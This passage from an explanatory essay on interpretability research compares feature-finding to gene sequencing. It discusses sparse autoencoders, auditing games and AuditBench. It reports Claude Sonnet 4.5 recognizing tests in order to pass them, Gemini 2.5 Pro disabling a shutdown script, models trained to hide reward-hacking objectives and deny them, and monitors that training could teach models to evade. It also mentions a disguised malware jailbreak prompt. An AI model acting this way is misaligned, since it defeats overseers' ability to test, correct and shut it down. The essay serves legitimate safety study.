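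The dominant direction also distorted a common test of which features matter. Researchers often rank features by how much worse the model's predictions become when they switch each one off. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match when Delisle and Tan trained another autoencoder from a different random start, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. The features ranked as most important therefore mostly depended on the random start. Removing the dominant direction first largely fixed this problem.

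A method can explain most of the variance in a model's activity without explaining its output, because the output can depend heavily on a part of the activity that varies very little. Suppose the activity consists of two independent signals, one with ten times the amplitude of the other, and the model's answer depends only on the smaller one. A method that reconstructs only the larger signal explains 100/101, or 99 percent, of the variance but none of the model's behavior.

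Shi and colleagues describe a real case close to this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) estimated, for each token in a model's vocabulary, which direction in the activity most affects the chance of producing that token now or later. They then isolated the part of a concept's activity that they could build from 16 of these directions, which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped this part for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers on 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest, which held more than nine-tenths of the variance, had this effect on 5 percent of trials.

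The researchers had chosen the small part for its influence on words, so that influence is not surprising. They also used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues knew of no replication. The experiment does show that a share of variance can be a very poor guide to a share of behavior, but it does not show that sparse autoencoders miss this part of the activity. Conversely, Braun and colleagues found that in one model the direction with the most variance had no detectable effect on behavior after the first token, although 593 of an autoencoder's features were devoted to it.

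Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the smallest part of a model's computation that would approximate its full output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and the rest mainly made finer adjustments. Together with Engels's finding that the unexplained remainder affects predictions roughly in proportion to its size, this suggests that on typical text a small omission usually has little effect on predictions.

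Typical text is a weak test of rare behavior, though. If part of the remainder mattered on only one token in 100,000, and leaving it out there raised the model's prediction error by 5 units, the average error would rise by only 0.00005 units, too little to notice. Ameisen and colleagues found that the remainder mattered a great deal on one prompt, which asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware and disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

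## Whether interpretability can study only the parts judged important

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much it matters that some of a model's activity remains unexplained, like the part behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal. Some want to explain everything a network does so they could eventually rule out dangerous behavior. Others choose a question about a model, such as whether it is lying, and study only what helps answer it.

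### Accounting for everything

In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the goals of interpretability research at Anthropic, Olah (2023) wanted to be able to say that a model will never lie to people or manipulate them. Ordinary tests can't establish this, because they cover only the prompts somebody tried. Researchers with a complete list of a model's features could check it for anything dangerous, including dangers nobody had thought to test for. This goal is known as enumerative safety.

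A complete list of features would not be enough, though, because any model that has learned about people will have features for lying. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power seeking and dangerous information in Claude 3 Sonnet, but did not think their existence alone showed how dangerous the model was. It would be more useful to show that the features for lying play no part in producing the model's answers to users. For that, researchers would also need to know how the features affect one another. Olah called the whole idea "vague, highly speculative" and thought it had a significant chance of failing.

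Olah also had a reason to distrust research that starts from a chosen question. Suppose someone wants to know whether one layer of an image model detects dog heads, and a probe trained on the layer's activity identifies them very accurately. But the layer may only detect snouts, fur and eyes, which a later layer combines into a dog head. The probe would still work, because those features usually occur together. A large network computes so much that a researcher with a mistaken hypothesis can usually find something that correlates with it.

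Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wrote the best-known recent defense of the ambitious goal, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step, often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that understanding lasts longer than tricks do, because developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

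Gao thinks interpretability is making progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a small language model using over 1,500 channels across more than two dozen attention heads, and they left out the MLPs. Gao's group has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the group trained new models to be easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show that existing models can be explained as simply. Every existing method also scores zero on the field's strictest measures of explanation. Gao hopes to reach an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

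One reader replied that no one could fully understand a model, because models absorb more detail from the world than a person could keep in mind. Gao might settle for being able to answer any one question about a model, given enough time. The reader thought this was no easier, since a perfect answer would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. This is a good objection to promising complete understanding, but it applies equally to anyone who wants certainty about a few chosen parts.

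### Starting from a question

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, used to share the ambitious goal and spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, and reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared two ways of detecting harmful intent from a model's internal activity. One used features from a sparse autoencoder, and the other used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity that researchers fit to labeled examples. The linear probe did better, which disappointed the team. The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the team had used the autoencoder's features to find and remove misleading patterns in the examples, which probably helped the probe too. But the team thought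 it could have found those patterns in simpler ways.

That December the team published its new agenda, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It advises researchers to pick a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a task on today's models that would show progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. The team regretted judging its autoencoders by how well they rebuilt a model's activity, because it could not say how much a lower error helped or how low the error had to be before the features became useful.

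Its main example was Anthropic's 2025 safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behavior on the usual tests had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activity on one pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction for "this is a test", then subtracted that direction while the model worked. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The team understood very little of what else was happening in the model, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple direction.

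In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behavior without needing to look inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

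In both cases the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody expected, such as features that indicate whether a model has learned any facts about a person. Once researchers know what they want to study, the team thinks it is better to collect examples of it and use a simpler tool. Genetics now divides the work in a similar way. For example, researchers found *RNU4-2* by using whole genomes and can now detect it with a few cheap probes.

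Some readers thought this agenda gave up too much. In the replies to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, one argued that it is nearly impossible to predict what the most important breakthroughs will be good for, and that Darwin, before inventing the theory of evolution, could not have known how it would change the world. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team does not want ambitious work to stop, but wants people to judge it by what it lets them do.

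Anthropic has moved in the same direction but still uses broader methods. It says its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models to detect unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning. One newer method trains Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text.

### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether a targeted search could find something a model had learned to conceal. After basic training, language models usually go through a stage in which a second model, called a reward model, scores their answers in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, which a language model can learn to exploit. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it.

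*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers gave the model documents about 52 invented biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend movies or use unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to deny doing so. Three of the four teams identified the objective, according to United Nations University.

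The teams could have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which revealed information about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples. They could also have it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, which revealed such information in 11.4 percent. They also had a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the documents about the biases. This made it more likely to have features for the biases, but an outside auditor would not normally have such an autoencoder.

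Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved it 13 percent of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. The rate rose to 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to solving it.

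The audit shows that people can find a hidden objective without anything close to a complete account of a model. But it covered only one model, and the organizers had deliberately given that model a hidden objective.

In the replication, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both of the sampling tricks almost never worked after the final stage of training taught the model to resist questioning. A sparse autoencoder still found a feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about biases. In the original Llama, though, the same feature had responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms and discussions of machine learning. The researchers recognized its connection to the biases because they already knew about them, and they were unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't. Biologists had the same trouble with a tag of unknown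 function.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such searches succeed in a larger test. It used 56 versions of Llama, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool had another model write many different texts for the target to continue, and did not look inside the target.

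Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though other interpretability tools helped on some of the easier types. This is evidence against relying on today's interpretability tools for audits. It is weaker evidence about what the tools can reveal, because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model by the standards of late 2026 and sometimes failed to use a tool or to draw the right conclusion from the results.

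### What could play the part of messenger RNA

Biologists could use messenger RNA as a ready-made rule for choosing what to sequence. A neural network makes no separate copy of its important parts, so interpretability researchers have to choose a rule themselves.

One possible rule is to study only the most frequent concepts. A sparse autoencoder applies this rule automatically, since it tends to leave out rare ones. This is a poor rule for safety research, because the most worrying concepts are often rare. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a "low-frequency concept domain". Researchers can improve their chances of finding these concepts by training the autoencoder on text about the subject, as Anthropic did before its audit. Biologists did much the same when they made a cDNA library from the tissue where they expected a gene to be expressed, but they had to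 know which tissue to choose.

Researchers can also select features by their effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues found this essential for identifying the features that a computation depended on, and it helped them find features behind Sonnet's refusals of harmful requests. The method also works on rare features, but only if someone tries a prompt on which they matter. A mechanism that acts only when a certain phrase appears will have no effect on prompts without that phrase, just as a gene active only in an embryo will be missing from an adult's cDNA.

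Selecting features by the effect of switching them off one at a time can also miss important ones, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate, as the remaining enhancers did in mice. The DeepMind team calls this self-repair and lists it among the obstacles to full understanding.

The third option is to train a probe for a named concept, such as deception. This is close to Bernard Davis's proposal to sequence DNA with a known function. Training a probe takes little compute, and the probe can find a rare concept if researchers have enough examples of it. But this approach misses any concept that nobody has thought to name. A probe can also detect something narrower than its name suggests. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss subtler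 lies.

Selecting genes by their messenger RNA did not depend on what biologists already thought was important, so Venter's group could find hundreds of genes that nobody had been looking for. In that respect it was a better rule than a probe, which looks for something researchers have already chosen. Selecting parts of a model by frequency or effect can also turn up surprises, but the results still depend on which text researchers choose to run through the model.

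### Whether the rest can wait

Sequencing genes first did no lasting damage, because biologists could still sequence the rest of the DNA later. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, also stay available as long as somebody keeps the file. A team that starts with a few chosen features can return to the others, so the order of work matters less than whether anyone eventually studies the remaining features.

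But a complete account of a network may take a long time even when we have all of its numbers. Geneticists have had the human sequence since 2003 and still can't identify most of the letters that natural selection preserves.

Waiting made sense for biologists partly because sequencing was getting cheaper. Explaining networks may get cheaper too, if AI systems can do most of the work, as Anthropic's auditing agents already do on a small scale. Olah expected that this might be necessary but worried about relying on one AI system to check the safety of another. If the checking system is itself unsafe, its reports may be wrong.

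Waiting also carries a risk that it did not carry with the genome, because the DNA that biologists left unread was not going to do anything new in the meantime. A company may release a model to millions of people before anyone studies it again, and then replace it with another model that researchers have to study in turn. How much work they have to repeat depends on whether different models learn the same features. Olah compared the bad case to a world in which every species had cells with completely different parts, so that studying one species would reveal little about the next. Many features do recur across image models, and Olah expected the same of networks in general, at least to some extent.

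### Models that change in response to the test

Sequencing a gene does not change it, and genes did not evolve under any pressure to evade sequencing. But developers keep training their models, often using the results of their own tests. If they train a model until a monitor stops flagging it for deception, they may have removed the deception or taught the model to deceive in a way the monitor can't detect.

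*AuditBench* shows how much training can weaken a test. It trained models not to admit to their hidden behaviors, with a weaker and a stronger method. For models that had learned their behavior from example conversations, the best tools gave a modest advantage after the weaker training and almost none after the stronger. This training targeted what the models said, not their internal activity, so the results do not show that models can learn to evade interpretability tools. In the replication of the hidden-objective audit, the autoencoder feature remained active after the model had stopped confessing.

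But if developers trained against an interpretability tool, the same thing might happen to it. One reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* calls this the main limit on the pragmatic approach, since using such tools to correct a model rewards obfuscation. Developers could slow this by using a tool only to choose between finished models. The reply also suggests that a deeper understanding may be harder to evade and would let developers fix the cause of a problem instead of suppressing the signal. That is plausible, because a probe reads only one of thousands of directions. But nobody has a complete account of a model to test this with, and an incomplete one still leaves some activity unchecked.

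A test can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because it recognized the tests. Biologists had many problems with contaminated and incomplete libraries, but they never had to worry that sequencing DNA would change how it behaved.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Researchers who want to find something useful can leave gaps, because a confirmed discovery is valuable however much else they missed. The people who developed Casgevy needed to understand one enhancer of *BCL11A*, and the treatment worked even though they did not understand most other enhancers. Likewise, Lindsey's team needed only one direction to show that Sonnet 4.5's score was misleading.

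Gaps matter much more to someone who wants to show that a model contains nothing harmful. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda does not expect researchers ever to understand enough to give the "robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". A search that finds nothing can still lower the odds that the model contains a harmful mechanism, and it lowers them more if the search was likely to find such a mechanism had there been one.

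Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a harmful mechanism and that the search never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 contain the mechanism and 900 don't. If the search catches the mechanism 90 percent of the time, it misses 10 harmful models, so 10 of the 910 models that come up clean are harmful, or about 1 percent. If it catches the mechanism only 20 percent of the time, it misses 80, so 80 of the 980 clean models are harmful, or about 8 percent. In general, if *p* is the chance before the search that a model contains the mechanism and *s* is the chance that the search catches it when present, the chance that remains after a clean result is *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*).

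The success rates from *AuditBench* fall between these two cases.

| Search | Chance of catching the mechanism | Chance that remains after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed good search | 90% | 1.1% |
| Best tool in *AuditBench* | 58% | 4.5% |
| Conversation alone in *AuditBench* | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Assumed poor search | 20% | 8.2% |

The middle rows are probably optimistic. The investigator in *AuditBench* always made ten guesses and needed only one to be right, whereas a real auditor would have to check all ten and decide whether any was a true problem. Behaviors that researchers plant may also be easier or harder to find than ones that arise on their own. To lower the chance from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, a search would have to catch the mechanism 99.1 percent of the time, far more often than any tool in *AuditBench* did on average.

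Repeating a poor search can help a lot, but only if it misses things by chance. Ten independent searches, each with a 20 percent chance of success, would together have an 89 percent chance of finding the mechanism if it exists. If all ten found nothing, the chance that it exists would be about 1.2 percent. If the search instead always finds one kind of mechanism in five and never finds the other four, its average success rate is still 20 percent. But after ten searches that find nothing, the chance that the mechanism exists is about 8 percent. Similarly, reading more cDNA clones could reveal a rare messenger RNA but not a gene that was inactive in the tissue.

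Real searches seem to mix the two. In *AuditBench*, the investigator using conversation alone identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations from another auditing program, it identified the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in only 37, and its overall success rate fell slightly. An auditor who has already run one kind of search several times may therefore learn more from a different kind, even one with a lower average success rate.
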